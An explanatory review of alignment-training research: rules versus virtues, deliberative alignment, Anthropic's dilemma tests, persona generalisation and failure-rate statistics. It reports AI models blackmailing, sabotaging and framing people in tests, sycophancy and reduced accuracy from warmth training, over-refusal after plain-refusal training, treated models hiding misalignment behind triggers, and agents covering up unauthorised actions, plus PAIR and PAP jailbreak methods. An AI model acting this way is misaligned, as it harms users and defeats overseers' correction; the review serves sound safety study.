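OpenAI tries to reduce ambiguity by adding short examples near difficult boundaries, most with both a good and a bad reply. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply helps, while the bad one first demands an ethical justification. A few examples like these, or like the five doubtful cases of "running a program", can resolve more ambiguity than many random ones.

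### Virtues as the target

In *Aligning to Virtues*, the researcher Richard Ngo makes a different case for character, based on problems with three alternatives. An AI that pursues good outcomes has a reason to seek power, one that obeys its users will help harmful users, and one that follows fixed principles will be too strict in some situations and too lax in others. Ngo would rather have politicians with integrity, kindness and a sense of duty than politicians of any of these three types, and he suggests aiming for the same character in AI. A person can mislead others without breaking a rule against lying, but someone who has internalised honesty tries to make sure that others understand correctly.

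Ngo also expects virtues to survive pressure. A person who weighs consequences can argue themselves into a white lie more easily than one strongly committed to honesty. A company might therefore be able to let customers fine-tune a virtuous model with less risk of misuse. This prediction is testable. Narrow fine-tuning easily changes today's assistants, which counts against the prediction unless those assistants were never virtuous in Ngo's sense.

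Ngo admits that the main drawback of virtues is that they leave an AI more room to decide, so developers will find it harder to tell whether training has worked. Suppose two reviewers agree on 99 of 100 replies when they check a rule about citing sources, but on only 85 when they check for integrity. A developer can't use the integrity labels to confirm an error rate of 1%. Extra reviewers would help if the disagreements were random, but not if the reviewers mean different things by integrity.

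Two readers made that objection. One asked whom or what an AI should be dutiful to. The other, a committed consequentialist, argued that people agree on words such as "honour" but disagree enormously about how to apply them. He or she added that an aviation regulator should be judged by whether planes crash, not by whether its head is admirable. Ngo answered a similar challenge by saying that a virtue can include concern for results, just as loving someone includes wanting things to go well for them.

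### One principle or many

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment comparing very short guidance with more specific guidance. The researchers gave a language model a question, two responses and a written principle, asked it which response was better, and used its answers to train preference models. For one preference model, they wrote four principles for each of five unwanted traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. For another, they used only various wordings of the instruction to do what is best for humanity.

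With 97,706 comparisons, the general guidance produced a preference model that was only slightly worse than the specialised one at detecting the five traits. The general model was better at detecting ordinary harmful replies than a preference model trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Kundu and colleagues then used the general preference model for reinforcement learning. When they included human comparisons about helpfulness, crowdworkers found the resulting assistant almost as harmless as one trained with principles aimed at harmful replies. It also expressed less desire for power. An assistant trained without those comparisons became evasive after about 250 training steps. When they asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it recommended consulting human experts.

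A principle this short works only because the model already has some idea of what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the model gets the meaning of that phrase from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before release. Kundu and colleagues also found that detailed principles still gave them finer control over particular harms. Many of their tests measured what models said about themselves, which is weak evidence of what today's agents would do with real tools.

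### Training a model on the text of its rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes the clearest argument that rules can save data. Earlier methods used written policies only to label examples, so the model had to infer the policy from the labels. OpenAI blamed this for poor data efficiency and poorly placed boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable requests. In learning theory terms, stating the policy eliminates most candidate policies before the model sees an example.

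The method has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Add the relevant policy to its instructions, and have it reason about the policy before it answers each request. Another model, which can also see the policy, filters the results.
3. Remove the policy from the instructions and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. It now has to recall the policy without seeing it.
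4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with scores from the model that can see the policy.

People write the policies but not the reasoning or answers. In one example, a user asks in a simple cipher how a website can take payments that the police can't trace. The model o1 decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. This shows that a model trained on written rules need not be overcautious. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching the rules, because o1 was also built to reason at length before answering and differed from the other models in many other ways.

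### What happened when Anthropic taught reasons

Kutasov and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasons. In their tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials. They concluded that the company's training had left a gap, not that it had accidentally rewarded such conduct. Nearly all the safety data consisted of ordinary conversations, while the tests let the model act through tools such as email.

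The team tried training on similar dilemmas. They generated about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, and used another model to remove any in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on the remaining examples of correct conduct reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts with Anthropic's usual preference model worked even less well, perhaps because that model assessed such situations poorly.

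Next, they changed how the assistant explained itself. While generating the transcripts, they added instructions saying, for example, that the assistant is deeply opposed to deception and leaves final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, much as OpenAI removes its policies. The assistant still declined to misbehave, but it now said more about its ethical obligations. These explanations appeared in the visible reply because the team had turned off the model's separate private reasoning.

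| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the dilemma tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct conduct with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. When the researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set, they got similar results.

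The advice conversations matched the largest set of dilemmas with 28 times less text. In them, a user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one, the security architect of a power grid asks how far to relax a limit on automated defences. Attackers are moving faster than staff can approve a response, but an automated response once accidentally cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a figure because the people who know the grid should decide. It explains why the earlier accident matters and suggests allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

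Without Claude's final rewriting of the replies, misbehaviour was 19%, close to the original 22%, so asking for advice was not enough by itself to make the data effective. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised misbehaviour only to 2%, a rise within the margin of error.

Training on the advice data also gave the best results on the separate audits, where training on the dilemmas didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone during the tests. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Training on situations like those in a test can therefore hide a problem the test is meant to find.

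### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also taught reasons through document training. A large set of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. These figures are for the blackmail test alone, in a model with only general fine-tuning, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

About 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, portrayed a character with good mental health who set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. The stories weren't about blackmail, but adding them to other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. This fits the view that training selects a persona, but the researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

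Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same information written as questions and answers. The team suspects that a model treats documents as a source of facts, but that training it to answer questions about unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up. The best documents looked like ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution openly, as a student's essay might. The blackmail rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens, over 100 times the size of the advice set.

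A model could also memorise the constitution without acting on it. Among the trained models, those that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less, so the models had absorbed at least some of the content. But they answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

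To test whether later training would undo the gains, the team put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Three had trained on documents about the constitution and one had not. The three kept their advantage on the dilemma tests, the questions about the constitution and the audits.

More varied environments also helped. The researchers took ordinary conversations with harmful requests and added more complex instructions and descriptions of tools, without changing the requests. The tools were never useful for the request, but adding these environments still made scores on the dilemma tests improve faster during reinforcement learning, by a small but significant amount.

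Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed graders, and they tested for a limited set of failures. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models at one company, and they can't fully explain why documents work better than conversations. Despite the progress on blackmail, Anthropic later found other concerning behaviour when it searched a broader range of simulated workplaces.

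A team at Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on sample conversations brought mild to significant improvements on all four of the team's alignment tests, and training on documents helped on most of them. The documents were much harder to get right. The team spent weeks on versions that damaged the model's abilities, and its early models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

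Its sample conversations also taught an unintended rule. To teach the model when to check what a user wants, the team wrote examples in which it asked for clarification. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". If every example shows the assistant using a trait, the simplest rule for the model to learn is to always use it. A data set for teaching tact therefore also needs conversations in which the tactful reply is simply to answer the question.

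### Extrapolating to one failure in a thousand

A developer might want to know how much data it would take to reduce misbehaviour to 0.1%. The table has two points for dilemmas with ethical reasoning: about 3% at 29 million tokens and about 1% at 85 million. Error often falls as a power of the amount of data, so suppose that

rate = c × N^(−a)

where N is the number of tokens and c and a are constants. The two points give a = ln 3 / ln(85/29), or about 1.02. Reducing the rate by another factor of ten then takes 10^(1/1.02), or about 9.5, times as much data. That comes to about 800 million tokens.

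The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate is nearly worthless. A power law has two constants, so it can fit any two points exactly, and two points can't show whether it is the right curve. The same points also fit a curve in which each additional 56 million tokens divides the rate by three, and on that curve the rate would reach 0.1% at about 200 million tokens. If 0.5% of trials involved a kind of situation that such examples never address, no amount of them would bring the rate down to 0.1%.

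Rounding alone makes the answer very uncertain. The 3% and 1% could be rounded from 2.5% and 1.4%, which would put the target at about 11 billion tokens, or from 3.4% and 0.6%, which would put it at about 260 million.

The curve also fails where we can check it, predicting about 30% misbehaviour at 3 million tokens when the rate with no training is 22%. With the same amount of advice data, misbehaviour fell to 1%, so a token of one kind of data can have as much effect as many tokens of another. Even 85 million tokens of dilemmas did not improve the audit results, so 800 million might lower the rate to 0.1% on these three tests without improving behaviour elsewhere. To plan a budget, a developer would need perhaps five or six sizes of the same data set, repeated training runs at each size, and a separate curve for tests unlike the training data.

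### Detailed codes against cases

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared rules with cases directly. The rules, or "codes", were detailed safety policies modelled on OpenAI's and covering twelve categories of harm. The alternative was a short, general instruction to respect social norms and the law, plus illustrative cases. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 harmful requests. Depending on the version, the answers were plain refusals, reasoning from the codes, or reasoning from the short instruction and cases.

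They then attacked the models in two ways. In PAIR, another language model keeps revising a harmful request until the target model complies. In PAP, the attacker tries to persuade the model, here by misrepresenting the situation. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, so lower is better.

| Training | LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
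| None | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
| Plain refusals | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| Reasoning from detailed codes | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| Reasoning from a simple code and cases | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |

Cases beat codes in all four comparisons, though only slightly in one. But plain refusals beat both in three of the four, and by a wide margin on Deepthought.

Models trained on plain refusals also turned down harmless requests indiscriminately. Training on cases caused much less of this over-refusal. The share of harmless requests that LLaMA answered fell from 88.0% to 85.2%, and the share Deepthought answered fell from 88.8% to 86.6%.

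Jin and colleagues recovered this loss with reinforcement learning. The reward was −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for refusing without reasons, and 1 for refusing with any reasons. Afterwards the models answered 89.1% and 91.2% of harmless requests and resisted attacks better than before. On Deepthought, however, the attacks still succeeded 76% and 23% of the time, far more often than after plain refusal training. The better method depends on how many refusals of harmless requests a developer would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

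Putting the rules in the prompt takes no extra training data, but it helps only if the model can apply them under attack. Telling the untrained LLaMA model to reason over the detailed codes raised the success rate of PAP attacks from 19% to 62%, and the simple code with cases raised it to 56%. On Deepthought, which was built to reason, the same prompts lowered the rate from 49% to 27% and 20%, respectively.

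### What these comparisons mix together

It would be easy to conclude that reasons beat cases and cases beat rules, but most of these experiments changed several things at once.

Comparing the first two versions of Kutasov and colleagues' dilemma data comes closest to a fair test of teaching reasons, because the assistant behaves correctly in both. But the added instructions may have improved the replies in other ways, such as making them less grudging. The advice data differ from the dilemma data in subject, size and final rewriting. Since the advice data lost nearly all their effect without that rewriting, it may explain much of the apparent benefit of giving advice.

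Jin and colleagues changed both the length of the rules and whether they came with cases. They didn't train on the simple code alone or on the detailed codes with cases, so we can't tell from their results whether the cases helped or the long rules hurt.

Results can also depend on which model writes the examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that larger teacher models handled the safety requests in its training data better. When Gemini 3.1 Pro writes examples for Gemini 3 Flash, some of the improvement may come from copying a more capable model, regardless of what the examples teach. Anthropic's advice data avoid much of this problem because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations used to train copies of itself.

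Token counts are the least informative of these measures. A transcript with reasons may be longer than one without, and a document takes far more text than a reply to teach its lesson. Datasets with the same number of tokens can therefore cover different numbers of situations, and the amount of training can differ even when the number of transcripts is the same.

A cleaner experiment would start with, say, 3,000 situations and one correct action for each. The same model would write four replies to each situation, all about the same length and all taking that action. One would cite a rule, another would cite a similar case, a third would explain the reason, and the last would add only neutral detail. Every reply would get the same amount of editing. The developer could then train one model on each type of reply and compare the models on situations unlike any of the 3,000.

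### When a rule is the cheaper choice

An assistant that works from a rule can fail because it breaks the rule or because the rule is wrong for the situation. Training can reduce the first kind of failure but not the second. If following the rule gives the wrong result in a fraction b of conversations, the developer can meet a target failure rate of ε only if b is smaller than ε.

For "never claim to have run a program that did not run", b is close to zero. The developer can also use a log of which programs ran to check automatically whether the assistant obeyed, without a human reviewer. Explaining at length why such claims are wrong might still improve the assistant's honesty elsewhere, but the developer doesn't need such an explanation to get this behaviour.

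The rule "Always recommend professional help" is a worse choice. Suppose 5% of conversations are emotional and the recommendation is wrong in 10% of those. Then b is 0.5%, which meets an average target of 1%, but the assistant fails 10% of the people who come to it upset. It may also learn the self-protective attitude that Askell and colleagues fear. Adding exceptions would help until teaching the list took as many examples as teaching the judgement it replaced.

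Rules also take less work to update when the wanted behaviour keeps changing. If a company revises its refund policy every month, it can edit a paragraph in the assistant's instructions, whereas changing a disposition learned from thousands of examples would require retraining the model. For a few catastrophic acts, a developer may accept a rule that is occasionally too strict, because a model that weighs each case can be argued into a mistake.

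For the deleted files, a sensible developer would probably use both a rule and examples with reasons. The rule would require the assistant to report every deletion immediately, and software could check that it did. The examples would teach what software can't check from logs, such as telling the user which files matter most and not leaving the news to the last line of a cheerful summary.

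## Testing whether the trait carries over to new situations

If an assistant admits in every test that it deleted files, it may have learned honesty, or it may only have learned to report deletions. To find out which, the developer has to test it in situations that weren't in the training data and measure how often it is still honest, because either kind of assistant would pass more tests with deleted files.

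### Setting up the test

A new situation can differ from the training data in topic (medicine instead of software), in task (summarising a report instead of giving advice) or in format (a long job with tools instead of a chat). Crossing three topics with three tasks and two formats gives a grid of 18 cells, each with its own prompts. The test then has five steps:

1. Choose a few cells for training, such as advice and tutoring about software and finance in ordinary chats, and hold out the rest. Some held-out cells should differ from a training cell in only one respect, so that the developer can trace a drop in honesty to the topic, the task or the format.
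2. Measure the rate of honest replies in every cell before training.
3. Train one copy of the model on honest replies and another on ordinary replies to the same prompts.
4. Measure both copies in every cell, and check their general ability and how often they refuse.
5. Repeat with several amounts of data, say 250, 1,000 and 4,000 examples, and plot the rate in the held-out cells against the rate in the trained ones.

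The second copy in step 3 is a control. Any fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, so the difference between the two copies shows the effect of the honest replies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes a benchmark for bad conduct that also uses controls. For 12 of 13 harmful data sets, the team trained a control model on good replies to the same prompts. They also removed test questions whose subject matched the training data, and dropped a behaviour from the results if fewer than 100 questions remained. They scored eight behaviours separately, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ a lot in which behaviours had changed.

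With 400 prompts in a cell, a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 points, small enough to detect a large drop. But if one grader marks every cell, an assistant that has learned to satisfy that grader will pass them all, so some cells need a different grader.

If a developer adds examples of a weak cell to the training data, that may fix the weakness, but the cell will no longer test whether the trait carries over, and the developer will need a new one. Anthropic ran into this problem with its dilemma tests.

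### A straight line between two domains

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in which the topic changed. They taught five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, one of two unwanted personas. The unsafe persona gives dangerous advice, such as telling a new skateboarder to start with big flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. The sycophantic persona agrees with whatever the user believes, even that people with high blood sugar can lower their insulin dose without seeing a doctor.

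The researchers taught models the unsafe persona using advice about either medicine or extreme sports, and the sycophantic persona using either legal or medical advice. A language model then judged how often each trained model showed the persona in its training domain and in four or five others, such as cooking and home repairs. The researchers varied the training settings widely, so the models ranged from hardly picking up the persona to showing it in almost every reply.

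Each training run gave a rate in the trained domain and a rate in each new one. To compare them, the researchers used the *probit transform*. The probit of a rate p is the number z such that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z with probability p. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% about 1, and 97.7% about 2. The transform stretches both ends of the scale, so the step from 99% to 99.9% is about as large as the one from 70% to 90%.

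After this transform, the points lay close to a straight line:

probit(rate in new domain) ≈ α + β × probit(rate in trained domain)

The intercept α and the slope β differ between pairs of domains, but within a pair, different models and training settings mostly shared the same line. R², the share of the variation in the new domain that the line accounts for, was at least 0.9 in all 14 main comparisons, each of which pooled the five models.

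The rates depended heavily on the judge. The main judge counted 25.4% of about 547,000 replies as unsafe, while a second judge, using another study's definition of misalignment, counted only 4.3%. Both sets of rates followed a line, but a developer shouldn't mix scores from two judges on one plot.

The line was less reliable for models left out of the fit. When the team fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the fifth model's average every time. OLMo 3 was one cause of the poor predictions, because its slope from sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

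*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning. It studies instructions to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone who tolerates risk. Training changed the effects of these instructions in partly predictable ways within some models, but patterns borrowed from another model barely improved the predictions. After the researchers reworded the instructions, fitting a new pattern predicted answers better than rescaling the old one in all six pairs of models tested. These are effects of prompts, not trained traits, but they are a reason to fit the line on the model the developer plans to release.

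### What the line would mean for a data budget

Suppose a developer has fitted a line for honesty, with an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the slope is within the range that Mukherjee and colleagues found for unsafe advice.

| Honest replies in the trained domain | Probit | 0.6 × probit − 0.5 | Honest replies in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.27 | 61% |
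| 99% | 2.33 | 0.90 | 81% |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 1.35 | 91% |

Raising the success rate in the trained domain from 90% to 99.9% makes failures there 100 times rarer, but failures in the new domain become only about 4.5 times rarer, falling from 39% to 9%. The last step, from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as many examples under the bound for clean labels and roughly halves the failures in the new domain.

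Reaching 99% in the new domain this way would be impractical, because the assistant could fail only about once in 800,000 replies in the trained domain. The conjunction that needed 2,500 clean examples for an error of 1% would need about 20 million to reach that error rate. A steeper line would help far more. With a slope of 0.9 and the same intercept, 99% in the trained domain would give 94% in the new one, with no extra examples.

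A simple model could explain such a line. Suppose each situation has a level of difficulty, and the assistant is honest whenever the strength of its honesty exceeds that level. If difficulty follows a bell curve in each domain, the honesty rates in the two domains lie exactly on a probit line. The slope is the spread of difficulty in the trained domain divided by the spread in the new one, and the intercept is negative if the new domain is harder on average. A slope of 0.6 would then mean that difficulty varies more in the new domain, which has more situations too hard for a little extra honesty to overcome. This model is only an illustration, and Mukherjee and colleagues don't offer it as an explanation of their result.

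The last row of the table also goes beyond what they could measure. They tested 256 prompts in each trained domain, and their formula, which adds half a success to keep the probit finite, counts even a perfect score as 99.8%. The line may not stay straight out to one failure in 800,000.

Every model in the study was also learning to behave badly, and one that is learning to be honest might follow a different line or none. The line for unsafe replies can be converted into one for safe replies by reversing the intercept's sign and keeping the slope, but it still describes the same models. The relation hasn't been tested for honesty and care, so a developer has to measure it before relying on it.

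### Moving along the line and changing it

Changing the usual training settings mostly moved models along the line. When longer training or a higher learning rate made the persona more common in the trained domain, its rate in the new domain rose by about as much as the line predicted. Low-rank updates and weight decay, two standard ways of limiting how much training changes a model, changed the slope by at most 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B. They reduced the spread of bad advice mainly by making the model learn less of it.

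Adding more examples of one kind didn't close the gap between domains either, which may be the most important result for a developer setting a budget. The evidence is narrow, however. The team varied the number of examples on only one model, from 2,048 to 6,144, and each set covered a single domain. They did not test spreading the same number of examples over several domains, which could well change the result.

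Training only some of the model's layers did change the slope. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and these models have between 28 and 64. Unsafe advice spread less when the researchers trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. In OLMo 3, the slope from medicine to sports was 0.69 for the last three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 1.15 for the first three.

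Sycophancy didn't follow this pattern. Whichever layers the team trained, the models were about as sycophantic in new domains as in the trained one. So even two unwanted traits can spread differently, and a slope measured for one trait doesn't reliably predict the slope for another.

Mukherjee and colleagues wanted to contain a bad trait, whereas a developer teaching honesty wants the steepest slope possible. Training the early layers might help that developer, but the researchers didn't test a desirable trait and can't yet explain why the depth of the trained layers matters. When they steered Qwen2.5-14B's activations instead of training the model, the middle layers had the largest effect and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

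Earlier training could also change how a trait carries over. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from the same fine-tuning, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

### Changing the task matters more than changing the topic

Mukherjee and colleagues' persona tests covered different topics, but the models were still giving advice. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the topic and the task separately. They paired three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and each of the 12 combinations had 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts. They then trained a separate model on harmful replies from each combination and tested each model on all 12.

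The harmful conduct spread easily to other topics, but its strength varied more from task to task. It was usually most common when the test used the same task as the training data. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, possibly because the model can directly tell the user what to do in both tasks.

Part of the difference could arise because some prompts leave more room for a harmful answer that makes sense. A question about a risky investment, for example, leaves much more room than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate each prompt on this, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misaligned replies.

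They also ran the experiment in an artificial world where they controlled how similar the topics and tasks were. Each prompt was a sequence of abstract steps, and each task was a rule for choosing which steps to repeat. Every task had two coherent answers, such as the last step or the first, and the researchers arbitrarily called one aligned. They trained a small model from scratch to give the aligned answer, then fine-tuned it to give the other in a single cell. Again, the change spread further between similar tasks than between similar topics. It also spread further across topics when the model had learned the task well, though this result rests on only six tasks.

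If honesty spreads in the same way, an assistant that learned it from advice about software might give honest advice about medicine but leave the bad news out of a summary. A test that changes only the topic would miss this failure. It would also make sense to add training data for new tasks before adding data for new topics.

Training on good replies seemed to carry over more broadly than training on bad ones. Askin and colleagues trained the misaligned models on good replies from a single cell. For most cells, this brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. But these models had behaved well before the harmful training, so the good replies may have restored their earlier disposition rather than taught them a new one.

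The team also found that a model can pick up misalignment from a misaligned teacher even when the training prompts are harmless. In these experiments, teacher and student began as copies of the same model. The prompts affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined the topics and tasks in which that misalignment was strongest. Since language models now write or score much of the data for character training, the held-out cells should include any in which the teacher is known to behave badly, even if the training data contain nothing similar.

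### When another trait comes along

A trait can carry over well and bring an unwanted one with it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to be warmer. According to their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they rewrote the model's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned models ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o on the result.

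None of the rewriting was meant to teach errors, but the warm models made more of them on all four tests.

| Test | Average increase in errors |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories | 5.2 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The average increase was 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average on any of these tests. The 7.4-point figure is therefore a better guide to the typical effect. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to about 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

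Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. So the warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, seems to have caused the extra errors.

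One would expect this if the training selected a persona from human writing, where kind people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. The tests measured accuracy, not honesty, so they don't show whether the warm models knew the right answers and withheld them. Asking the same models neutrally what they believed, as MASK does, would help settle this.

Either way, a developer who trained for care and measured only warmth would have thought the training had worked. Tests that a developer might use to check for damage, such as those for knowledge and refusals, would mostly have shown nothing wrong. The grid therefore needs to cover related traits as well as the one being trained. For care, the most useful cells would include users who are both upset and mistaken, because kindness and accuracy are most likely to conflict there.

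### Successes, and a more pessimistic assessment

Some training aimed at good conduct has carried over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe AI agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that looked for ways to train away ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents searched the literature, proposed methods and data, trained a model for about half an hour at a time, and tried to improve its scores on several safety tests at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude improved models' performance on three public tests for privacy violations.

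The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. These results are evidence that desired behaviour can carry over to new situations, although the agents were working on failures that people had already identified and learned to measure.

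Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post explains the team's research priorities and isn't an experimental study, so this is best read as an informed judgement, not a measured rate. The team does have unusual access to the evidence, and Lindsey describes its work on incidents in which AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Such incidents show that training failed somewhere, but not whether the model had learned a good trait that didn't carry over or had never learned it.

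The two assessments are compatible because researchers who report a success usually measure improvement, while someone investigating an incident looks at what still goes wrong. Suppose training raises the rate of honest replies in a new domain from 50% to 81%. The improvement is large, but the assistant still misleads nearly one user in five. Similarly, OpenAI's training on health conversations greatly raised the score on impossible coding tasks but left it below half. A claim that a trait "generalises" therefore needs to include both the improvement over the control and the remaining failure rate.

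### Signs that a trait has not carried over

An assistant may give good answers about its values and then act worse than those answers suggest, as Google DeepMind's early models did. A developer can check for this by asking the assistant many times whether it should admit that a program's tests haven't run, then giving it coding tasks in which the tests haven't run. If it says yes 98% of the time but admits this in only 75% of the tasks, it has learned what honesty requires but doesn't always act on it.

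Success may also depend on the format of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites Dickson (2025), who found that the measured rate of misalignment depended heavily on the format of the response. The developer should therefore put the same question to the assistant as a chat message, as a field in a form and as a step in a longer job with tools. If honesty drops only in the form, the examples probably taught a habit specific to chat. But if it drops in the control model too, the form may only be hard to fill in correctly.

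The third thing to vary is the assistant's name or role. A shop might call it Robin and have it sell kitchens, and a customer might ask whether an oven has a fault. If the assistant knows of a fault and admits it under its own name but not as Robin, its honesty belongs to only one of the characters it plays. There is less direct evidence for this sign than for the other two, but the different answers that Anthropic's models gave about "Claude" and about "you" suggest that behavior can depend on the name or role, as do Claude Mythos 5.1's extra lies under some system prompts.

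To test this, the developer can keep the customer's question fixed and change only the name, then only the job, then both. Including roles unrelated to the trait is useful because an unexpected cue can affect the model's behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that some treatments for misalignment only hid it. The treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained a particular trigger.

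## Testing for rare failures and for loss of the trait

An assistant that lies once in 10,000 replies can still appear honest in every cell of the grid, because 400 prompts in a cell would rarely produce one of those lies. An assistant can also pass every test and then lose its honesty in the next round of training.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose an assistant misleads the user with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n honest replies in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

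(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When n trials produce no failures, the *rule of three* puts an upper limit of 3/n on the true failure rate, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can claim a rate below 1 in 100, but not a rate of zero.

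By the same rule, 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If people use the assistant ten million times a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures daily. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4,700 trials to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the bound doubles.

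Most public tests are far smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a flawed model would pass tests of various sizes without a single failure. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets in the review has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
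|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur argues that such tests still have value. Finding no failures in 520 prompts is strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000.

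### Why test prompts count for less

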